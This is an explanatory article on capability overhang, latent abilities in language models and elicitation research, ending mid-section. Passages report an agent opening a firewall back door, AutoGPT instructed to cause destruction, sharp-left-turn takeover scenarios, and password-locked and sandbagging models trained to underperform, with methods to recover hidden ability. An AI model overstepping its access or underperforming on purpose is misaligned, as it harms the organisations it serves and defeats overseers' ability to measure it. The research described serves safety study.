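# Capability overhang and the sudden emergence of goal-directed behaviour in advanced AI systems

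## What is a capability overhang, and why does it bear on goal-directed AI?

A capability overhang is a gap between what an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do and what it does with the prompts, training and equipment it has now. The term is mostly used for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn by predicting text, and often turn out to have abilities that nobody planned or tested for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the term to OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, in a passage that Willison (2023) reposted. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor the firms deploying the model knew everything it could do, and that people would discover this over the coming years, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either.

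Capability overhang also matters to AI safety researchers because a model might already have most of what a capable agent needs and lack only one last piece. Supplying that piece could turn a system that answers questions into one that pursues aims over many steps, and sooner than its makers expect. Some people also argue that such a system would settle on one aim and keep it. These claims are separate but easy to confuse, partly because "overhang" has several meanings.

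### Four uses of the word

In one use of the term, an overhang is unused computing capacity. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang* defines a hardware overhang as having more capable hardware than current algorithms can exploit, and a compute overhang as having more computing power than anyone is using to train leading models. The worry is that by the time someone develops a better algorithm, a large stock of chips would already be available to run it.

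Clark uses the term for abilities that the model itself already has, but that nobody has yet found the prompt, tool or little extra training to draw out. Researchers call this process elicitation. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, from the technology newsletter Mimsical, gives an example in which users of Claude Code, Anthropic's system for writing software, found a way to make it produce finished programs without human intervention.

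An agency overhang is a special case of unelicited ability in which a model's knowledge and skill at short tasks exceed its ability to plan and carry out long ones. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes a variant in which a goal-seeking system gets planning help from other models. Language models that forecast and plan well but have no goals of their own would be available for any later goal-seeking system to consult, so the first such system would not have to be a good planner itself. Without that help, it might have had no more influence on the world than an ordinary person who plans badly.

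The last sense, which concerns how people use AI, has become common in business writing. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what current models can do and what nearly everybody uses them for. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, attributes overhangs to how quickly models improve, and points out that slower improvement would shrink them, which would benefit the leading laboratories commercially. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that most large companies adopting AI have a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the rest of the company struggles to make use of it.

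Slow adoption and unelicited ability overlap. Mollick did not know that the model GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it built him an animated film trailer with it unasked. His essay is about the model's users, but this was a discovery about the model itself. Closing an adoption gap, for example by reorganising a company's accounts department around AI, changes the company rather than the model. Only unelicited abilities, and the agency overhang in particular, therefore bear on whether a model could turn into something that pursues goals.

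### Knowing the steps and carrying them out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to organise a school reunion. It gives a good answer: find the old class list, book a hall, send invitations, chase the replies and settle the numbers with the caterer. It can also write the invitation and a polite letter to the caterer. But it can't organise the reunion by itself, because it has no way to send the letters and no record of who has replied. If the hall cancels six weeks later, somebody has to notice that the reunion needs a new date and that the forty people who have already accepted need to be told.

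The model lacks equipment, such as an email account and a place to keep notes. It may also lack the skill to stay on a task when something goes wrong, or it may have that skill and never have had occasion to use it. Much of the dispute over overhangs comes from the difficulty of telling which is true from outside, and discussing it requires a few terms.

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text. The result is called a base model. Given a question about booking a hall, a base model may answer it or may continue with three more questions of the same sort, since either would be plausible text. All later training is called post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for good results, to produce the kind of assistant most people have used.

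A scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop for acting. An agent is a model in a scaffold that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward an outcome. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) lists the usual parts of a scaffold: persistent stores of information, tools for running code or controlling devices, a planning module, and the infrastructure that all this runs on. In practice, the planning module is some combination of memory, tool use and prompting. According to the paper, scaffolds are meant to let the underlying model act and to make up for its faults, but they only partly make up for the faults.

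Arguments about hidden ability often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* sampled attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a given problem on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance per try will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. Whether that counts as having the ability depends on the use. It is nearly enough for someone who can check the answers, but it is little help to an agent that must get each step right before taking the next.

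A terminal goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake and not as a means to another. If a reunion organiser's terminal goal is the party, they want the hall only as a place to hold it and would switch at once to a better hall.

### "The Agency Overhang"

The phrase "agency overhang" comes from *The Agency Overhang*, a forum post from the spring of 2023. Hobbyists had just begun wrapping the newly released GPT-4 in programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, simple scaffolds in which the model repeatedly writes prompts for itself. *The Agency Overhang* starts from the observation that language models were getting good at mental work that people do quickly, in some respects better than any human, but had little ability to carry out complex plans with many steps.

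The writer uses "agency" to mean "the ability to generate and carry out complex plans to do specific things", and gives running a software company or a cancer research programme as examples. A system is more agentic in this sense when its plans are more complex and take more steps.

The post argues that the missing ability could arrive fast, given the right training environment or scaffold. It might take weeks or months, or it might come all at once during training, in what safety researchers call a sharp left turn, where a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) had already tried to make that scenario more concrete and propose mechanisms for it. The writer thinks either pace would be very dangerous, because fast gains are risky in general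 and because people would be likely to underestimate how near the missing ability was.

The post's central claim is that the danger does not depend on how the gap closes. More training on the same kind of internet text, a new architecture, or better scaffolding might each close it. The result in each case is a system with superhuman abilities in many areas that can now also plan and execute. Such a system would be far better placed to acquire money and computing power, manipulate large groups of people, and improve itself. The writer suggests that a model good at coding could write itself a better scaffold, then use that to write a better one still, without the expensive hardware that training requires. The writer did not expect much from this at the time, since models were far worse programmers than people.

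This is a reasonable claim about where things end up, but it pays too little attention to how they get there. If closing the gap takes an enormous training run, only a handful of companies can do it, and they can test the result before releasing it. If a clever scaffold is enough, anyone who can pay for access to the model can do it after the tests are over. The post's practical complaints, that members of the public run open-ended experiments and that safety tests leave out the scaffold, have force only if a scaffold is enough.

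The proposed remedy is for laboratories to pause the large training runs that produce more powerful models and study the models they have. The writer firmly opposes rushing to build agents to use up the overhang. Laboratories would begin experiments on agency with GPT-3, and move up to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only after showing that they understand how goals form in the weaker systems. They would also keep results about agents' capabilities unpublished.

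Worries about a hardware overhang often lead to advice against pausing software development, because chips would accumulate during the pause and make the eventual jump in capability larger. An overhang of short-task skill grows with each new model, so a pause would stop it from growing. *LLMs as a planning overhang* complicates the choice. If the danger is that future agents will be able to consult brilliant advisers, there is some reason to build agents sooner, while the advisers are still mediocre. That would mean accepting the agents themselves, which *Agency Overhang* would certainly reject. The two positions start from nearly the same observation, so the observation alone does not settle the policy.

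All of this was about GPT-4, and agents have since changed considerably. Mollick judges that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks of human work when someone guides and equips them properly. The 2023 writer knew of nobody who had fine-tuned a model to work better inside a scaffold, and hoped that companies would prevent such fine-tuning. *DCAS* (2026) starts with models trained this way and tries to fix a side effect: a model trained in one scaffold carries planning habits that do not suit another.

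### The argument in four steps

The full case for worry, from hidden abilities to a system with one unchanging aim, needs four claims:

1. Models hold abilities that they do not show in ordinary use.
2. The gap between what they hold and what they show can close quickly and cheaply.
3. Closing it produces a system that pursues goals, and not only one that is better at tasks.
4. Systems that pursue goals tend toward a single fixed goal.

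Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. If someone gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them are true is about 40%. But some dangers don't depend on all of them. According to *The Agency Overhang*, within a day of AutoGPT's release someone had instructed it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible. A more capable agent could do great harm by following such an instruction, even if it had no goals of its own.

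The claim that models have unused abilities is the best supported of the four in its general form, and the Blender episode is an ordinary example. Agency requires a narrower claim, that the unused abilities include those needed for long tasks, such as noticing that a plan has failed and finding another. A model may have been trained on everything ever written about organising events and still lack these abilities, in which case developers would have to create them through further training because there would be nothing to elicit.

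Whether a gap counts as an overhang also depends on how quickly and cheaply developers can close it. If making a model act well over long tasks takes another year of large training runs, "overhang" is only a name for the next model's ordinary progress. Thompson's account of late 2025 supports the idea of an overhang, because he attributes the sudden usefulness of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 less to the model's release than to changes in the Claude Code harness around it. But GPT-4 and AutoGPT had been available for two and a half years by then, so the gap may have closed quickly after a long wait, or it may have closed slowly before people noticed.

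The step from skill to goals gets the least scrutiny, and the definition of agency in *The Agency Overhang* obscures it. A system could be fully able to carry out complex plans and still do nothing until told. Other definitions also describe agency as an ability. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, call it a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues for building highly capable AI without agency, defines it as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals", but does not specify whose goals. Completing a long task therefore shows agency under any of these definitions, but does not show that the system wants anything. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) reports that there are no adequate tools for measuring or controlling a system's agency.

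*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Windows on Theory, 2023) made an early case for separating intelligence from agency. It argued that nearly all the computation used to build a GPT model goes into making it continue sequences, and that a great many problems can be written as sequences to continue. Such a model might therefore become arbitrarily intelligent without being an agent. A commenter on the forum version replied that people can very easily turn such a model into an agent and that competition pushes them to do so. This is a good reply, but it does not show that the agent would have aims beyond those its user typed in.

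There is some evidence that agents act beyond their instructions. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for a tendency of models to behave as though they had goals of their own. Its example comes from a December 2025 preprint by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who found that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and in effect opened a back door in the company's firewall. An agent might do this because it has acquired some lasting aim or because it took a careless shortcut on its task, and a single incident is not enough to determine which.

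Even a system that pursues goals need not always pursue the same one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, describe agents that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals in ordinary language. If these written goals were an agent's only goals, its owner could change them by editing a file, and greater skill at pursuing them would not make them harder to change. An argument that capable systems drift toward one terminal goal therefore has to be about aims that training has put into the model itself, which are not in the file.

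## How can a model have abilities that it does not show?

A language model can give many responses to the same question. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A user who asks once sees only one of the possible responses. If good responses are possible but improbable, the model has an ability that its users will seldom notice.

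Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply this distinction to language models, defining performance as how closely a model's behaviour meets some standard of success and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or panic and fail despite knowing the material. A single test result is therefore weak evidence that an ability is present or absent, a point that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also makes about tests of models.

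A model may perform below its competence for several reasons. The test may demand something irrelevant to the ability being tested. If researchers ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, it often does worse than if they compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests locating a model's competence in those probabilities and its performance in its replies to prompts. The model may also have too little computation available before it must answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as researchers choose. It was given a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks and needing larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars"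 as the thing that was too big, and after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Finally, one learned process may interfere with another. Small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic can learn a general method while memorised answers still cause errors.

The weak point of the definition is the phrase "ideal conditions". Almost any failure can be blamed on conditions, so a claim of hidden competence is easy to make but has little support until someone gets the model to perform well without teaching it the ability in the process. The token-cue study of October 2026 comes close to doing this.

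### Two opening tokens

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) begins with an odd pattern in the answers of Olmo-3-7B, a small open base model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, half of the model's correct answers started with a full stop and a paragraph break, compared with only 14% of its incorrect answers. This opening contains no mathematics, so the researchers set out to separate the effect of how a response begins from the effect of the rest of the text.

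Call the problem *x*, the opening *c* and the continuation *y*. The probability of a whole response is then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the model opens in that way, and the second is the chance of a particular continuation after that opening. In ordinary use, a model's score depends on both, so a model could continue very well from a certain opening and still score badly because it seldom starts there. To isolate the second factor, the researchers typed the opening into the response and let the model continue. They did not change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

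They also found good openings without looking at any correct answers. A search over 100 practice problems produced the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to use. For each one, the researchers sampled 16 continuations on each of 30 problems and measured how far the final answers disagreed, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 continuations that ended in answer *a*. H is zero if all 16 agree and four bits if all 16 differ. The researchers discarded any opening that too often led to no answer, then chose the one with the lowest average entropy, because correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. A model can be consistently wrong, so agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, but it worked well here. When the researchers scored 500 openings against the real answers, the chosen opening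 came within 1.1 percentage points of the best.

The best opening for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop and paragraph break followed by "Okay". Fixing those two tokens at the start of its answer raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version that its developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for results, scored 75%. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Olmo-3-7B gained less on the hardest competition problems. In both models, reinforcement learning also made the favoured openings more likely.

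Ten random openings scored between 27% and 47%, so the cue's benefit did not come from adding just any opening. Longer responses do not fully explain it either. Cued responses were longer, but some other openings produced responses twice as long as these and did worse than no cue at all. The cue also kept its lead when the researchers cut responses off at the same length. An automated prompt-writing system that could see which answers were right wrote an opening about analysing the problem carefully, which reached only 67%.

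Repeated sampling gives the best evidence that the model already had the ability. Without any cue, Olmo-3-7B solved 94% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the cue raised this only to 95%. Even uncued, it used the winning opening about 14% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by a model's chance of success into those it has practically no chance of solving, those it sometimes solves, and those it solves reliably. The cue mostly moved problems from the middle group to the reliable one.

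### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

Olmo's developers have published its training data and intermediate versions, so Wang and colleagues could look for the source of the effect. Mid-training, a late stage of Olmo's training, included many worked solutions generated by other AI systems. These solutions contained a lot of deliberation and checking, and 83% of them began with "Okay". To test whether this data caused the effect, the researchers edited it and repeated mid-training from the same starting point.

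One edit replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the training data. A model trained on the unedited data got 2.4% of MATH-500 right when it had to begin its response with "Chicken", and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, the score under the same condition was 37.2%. These scores are well below 78% because the experiment used a tenth of the usual mid-training data, but a full-length run showed the same effect. The retrained model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food in other contexts.

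Opening with "Okay" also still worked, giving 38.3% accuracy, probably because even earlier training had tied the word to reasoning. But the probability of the model writing "Okay" after the paragraph break had fallen from 15% to about one in two million, so ordinary sampling would almost never have reached the good reasoning that followed it. After a further edit put "Okay," before questions in the training data, the same opening made the model write a new question and ignore the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

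Instructions depended just as much on association. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, close to the 15% for "Think step by step".

Training data helps explain the hidden ability. Olmo-3-7B learned its style of reasoning from examples its developers gave it, not by accident from the open internet, and the cue directed it to those examples. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, among the openings they tried, and they suggest that differences in training data may be the reason. So not every language model has a large reserve of reasoning ability that is easy to release. By the same logic, models whose training data included records of long tasks are the place to look for a latent ability to carry out such tasks.

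### Abilities that appear first on the inside

Experiments on smaller systems had already shown that an ability can form before prompts can elicit it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained simple image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training set. For part of training, the models produced something close to one of the familiar combinations, but they produced small blue circles when the researchers adjusted their internal representations directly. The ordinary input began to produce small blue circles only later in training.

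Park and colleagues' experiment with coloured circles shows that a model can suddenly acquire an ability internally before the ability appears in response to ordinary prompts. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts may therefore conclude that an ability emerged later than it did. Park and colleagues hypothesise that generative models in general acquire abilities in this way, but coloured circles are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

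Researchers can also draw out more realistic knowledge without an answer key. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a set of examples itself, for instance by marking each solution to a mathematics problem as correct or incorrect. Their method starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It looks for a set in which the model can predict each label well from all the others, and it penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same question as correct. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting labels.

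On tests of mathematical correctness and truthfulness, the method did as well as training on the true labels, even though the untrained model often did no better than guessing when simply asked. The researchers thought the result too good to be true, so they repeated it on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced it independently with different code. Another test was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 80% accuracy, against 60% for human annotators, so it brought out an ability that the annotators could not have taught.

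As expected, the method did no better than chance when the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only to judge which poem was better. The model could presumably recognise the word "sun" easily, but nothing in the task indicated that this was what counted. Searching for coherence finds the distinctions that are prominent in a model, and it can miss one that the model could easily apply if somebody pointed it out.

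### Hiding an ability on purpose

Nobody knows the full extent of an ordinary model's abilities, so researchers can't tell what share of them an elicitation method has found. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models with a hidden ability of known size. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. They then tried to recover the strong behaviour without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

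For tasks that need a long written answer, such as code or worked mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations in one subject also restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

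Training on a weaker model's answers did not restore the locked models' full ability, however many examples the researchers used. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, success depended on how good the locked model's visible behaviour was. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, so it has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good answer. In mathematics, where the locked models imitated a very poor model, rewarding correct answers recovered much less of their ability.

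These locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose abilities are hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the models to perform well and then hid that ability behind a simple rule. Further training can presumably undo such a rule more easily than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. In a small test, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amount was still small.

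Later work has mostly supported the finding that demonstrations succeed where prompts do not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that prompting was unreliable, while one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model trained to underperform. However, the demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes training on a few correct answers as a strong approach and the most widely used one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, a tiny fraction of the total, closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

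When an honest model improves after one demonstration, it is hard to tell what it could do beforehand. It too may have had unused ability, or the demonstration may have taught it something.

### Was the ability there, or did the prompt supply it?

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the ability. In their example of translating French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

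Many prompts fall somewhere between the two. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways a model can use the examples in its prompt. It can recognise a familiar task, which works to some extent even without correct labels and does not improve with more examples. Or it can learn a new rule from the examples, which improves with more examples and with model size. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports cases that recognition alone could not explain, and argues that models handle new tasks by forming new combinations of latent skills learned in pretraining.

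Information theory offers a way to put the difference in numbers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine training a model on examples one at a time and recording, before each, how badly it predicts the correct answer. They subtract the error that remains on new examples when training is over, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

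The term ℓ is the model's prediction error on example *i* just before training on it, and L_test is the finished model's average error. The sum, called the excess description length, estimates how much usable information the model gained from the examples. If the labels are random, the expected sum is zero because there is nothing to learn. If the sum is small but the model improves a lot, it probably had the ability already.

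*Bits That Count* uses a simple example to show how a little information can bring out an ability that a model already has. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can do the sum but may not give the reply the examiner wants, and a single demonstration is enough to show which kind of reply that is. In the paper's experiments, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. The amount depends on the training method, however, so the difference between eliciting and teaching is one of degree.

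For prompts and tools, a rough version of the same test is to check what the addition contains. The word "Okay" contains no mathematics, so the mathematics must have come from the model, whereas a dictionary does contain the translations. If someone pastes in the rules of a newly invented card game and the model plays it well, the model had a latent ability to learn a game from its rules, but no latent knowledge of that game. The ability to learn from supplied material is arguably more important to know about, since rules and dictionaries are easy to get.

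Tools also raise the question of what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They count only the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token as the model, and treat prompts and scaffolding as conditions of the test. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and that when a scaffold is elaborate enough, it makes sense to speak of a new model.

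When assessing a model's agency, it matters whether help lets the model use an ability it already has or supplies that ability. If a chatbot cannot organise a school reunion by itself, an email account lets it send letters it could already write. But a checklist with an instruction to contact everyone who has accepted if the hall cancels supplies the judgement that was in doubt. A scaffold may contain both, so success with the whole scaffold does not show which one the model needed.

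### From one response to a long task

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single responses that can be marked right or wrong, and much of it comes from open models far smaller than the leading ones. An agent has to make many decisions in a row. If each of 20 steps had a 78% chance of going right and no mistake could be repaired, the whole task would succeed less than 1% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but a test on one short problem doesn't measure whether a model has a latent ability to do so.

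Even within one response, the cue's effect depended on its position. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was around 70%. When they inserted it in any of the next four, accuracy was between 23% and 30%, below the 38% that the model scored without it. A phrase that helps a model at the start may do harm later, so there is little reason to expect one fixed phrase to keep an agent performing well for days.

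The search for cues would also be harder. Sixteen answers to a mathematics problem can be checked for agreement, but 16 plans for a reunion may all differ and all be good. Demonstrations of long tasks are available, but a record of a week's work contains so much information that a model that improved after training on it might have learned much of the ability from the record rather than already having it.

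Rapid improvement would not prove that a model already had an ability either. Donoway and colleagues describe a task on which a model can generalise only after it has encountered every one of several separate pieces of knowledge. If there are ten pieces and each example contains one chosen at random with equal probability, the model needs about 29 examples on average to encounter them all. Its progress can accelerate as it encounters the last pieces. From outside, this might look like the release of a hidden ability, although the model lacked some of the necessary knowledge until then.

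## Does further training create new abilities or bring out old ones?

Typing two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's mathematics score about as far as reinforcement learning did, so in that case the training probably just made an existing ability easier to reach. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of post-training in general. If it is, a base model's hidden abilities limit what training can bring out, and a method that uses little compute may work as well as one that uses a lot. If post-training creates new abilities, tests of the base model are a poor guide to what the model will be able to do afterward.

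*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviour that a model could already produce, and creation as changing what it can practically produce. Li and Liu consider it too crude to say that models trained on demonstrations only imitate while those trained on rewards discover things. A model that copies demonstrations from a much stronger model may learn something it could never have produced alone, and a reward may only make a common answer more common.

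### What a reward does to probabilities

Let *x* be a prompt and *y* a possible response. The base model gives that response the probability p₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it q(y | x). A grader, which may be a program, gives it a reward R(x, y), a number that is higher for better responses. Reward training that stays close to the base model looks for the *q* that maximises

E_q[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

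The first term is the average reward of the trained model's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's:

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y | x) · log [q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible responses and is zero if the two models agree exactly. Developers choose β, a positive number that sets how much the penalty for moving away from the base model counts relative to the reward. Increasing β keeps the trained model closer to the base model.

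The probabilities in *q* must add up to one. A standard way to maximise something under such a constraint is to add a term with an unknown multiplier, λ. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single response and setting the result to zero then gives

R(x, y) − β · (log [q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving this for *q* gives

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here exp(R/β) means *e* raised to the power R/β, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x). A response with an original probability of exactly zero will still have a probability of zero after training, whatever its reward.

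To compare two responses, *a* and *b*, divide one probability by the other. Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log [q(a | x)/q(b | x)] = log [p₀(a | x)/p₀(b | x)] + [R(x, a) − R(x, b)]/β

The log-odds of *a* against *b* after training equal the log-odds before training plus the reward advantage of *a* divided by β. A rare response overtakes a common one when that added term is larger than the logarithm of the original odds against it.

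### An abrupt change with nothing new in it

Suppose that someone asks a base model to fix a fault in a program. In 99.9% of its responses it suggests a change and stops. In the other 0.1% it also runs the program to check that the change works. The grader gives one more point to responses that include the check. The log-odds of checking start at log(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9, and reward training at different values of β would lead to these results:

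| β | Added to the log-odds (1/β) | Log-odds after training | Share of responses with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.9 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 5 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 0.145 | 6.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 13.1 | over 99.99% |

The log-odds rise steadily as 1/β rises, but the share of responses with the check hardly changes at first and then rises quickly around β = 0.145. The base model could already run the check, though 64 samples from it would have only a 6% chance of including the check even once. Someone who saw only the models trained at β = 0.5 and β = 0.1 might wrongly conclude that the second had acquired a new ability.

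The formula gives the best possible *q*, but real training may never reach it, because training can reward only the responses the model actually produces. If the model produces eight responses to each prompt, a response with a probability of 0.1% appears for fewer than one prompt in a hundred, which is enough to learn from over a long run. A response with a probability of one in a trillion would in practice never appear, although the formula would make it the more common of the two at any β below about 0.036.

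Many developers also weaken the penalty or leave it out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left it out of most of their training runs in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and set β to 0.001 when they included it. At that value, a reward advantage of one point multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of 1,000, so the penalty would hardly restrain a fully optimised model. A model trained this way stays near its base mostly because training learns from a limited number of samples and then stops.

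### What a model can practically reach

Language models give nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, including correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. Almost no ability would therefore count as new if "new" meant that the base model had no chance of showing it. Li and Liu instead use a looser idea, accessible support, which is the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Further training elicits an ability when it shifts probability within this set, and creates one when it enlarges the set.

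They distinguish four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The model already behaves in the desired way fairly often, and the training examples show that behaviour clearly. Training makes it dependable. Learning to answer in a fixed format is usually like this.
- **Tail reweighting.** The behaviour is rare, but it appears if someone takes enough samples, like the check in the example above. Training can make it common and so produce a large gain on a test.
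- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** The behaviour lies at the end of a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling practically never gets there. Training has to change how the model makes its attempts, for instance by saving promising partial solutions and extending them, rewarding useful intermediate steps, or letting the model get information from tools.
- **Unsupported.** The base model gives the behaviour no chance at all, so there is nothing to reward. Someone has to supply new data, new tools or a different model.

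Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme. It is equivalent to giving each response the reward β · log(p_demo/p₀), where p_demo is the response's probability among the demonstrations. Putting this reward into the formula for *q* gives p_demo, so the trained model matches the demonstrations. But the reward grows without limit as p₀ approaches zero, so training can't sensibly be described as adjusting existing probabilities if the demonstrations contain something the base model would never produce.

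Accessible support depends on the budget, so a behaviour may be out of reach with 100 samples but within reach with 10,000. Li and Liu accept that there is no single correct way to measure accessible support. Two groups of researchers can therefore agree about every result and still disagree about whether training created an ability, as happens in some of the dispute over reinforcement learning.

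### Evidence that training brings out existing abilities

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

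With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the grade-school problems it seldom got right, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25. As a model went through reinforcement learning, its score with one attempt rose from 26% to 43% on the training problems, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. The training had made it more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others. A model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each had.

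*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) extended the comparison to models that already reason at length before they answer. Yang compared 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the models their developers had started from. A trained model can score better because it finishes more often before running out of tokens, because its finished answers are right more often, or because it solves problems that the starting model could not. Yang counted a problem as beyond the starting model if that model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change in score. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from finished answers being right more often. Newly solvable problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

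Even that small figure probably overstates the number of new abilities. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just five held up as real differences after sampling more answers and reading the solutions. In most of the others, the starting model found the answer when given more attempts. However, all the starting models had already learned long reasoning, often from the output of stronger models, and Yang's comparison could not show whether that earlier training created abilities.

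### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to pinpoint where in a response reinforcement learning makes a difference. They ran a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, alongside a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, if both models ranked the same next token first, the base model sampled a token as usual. Otherwise, the software inserted the trained model's first choice, and both models continued from there.

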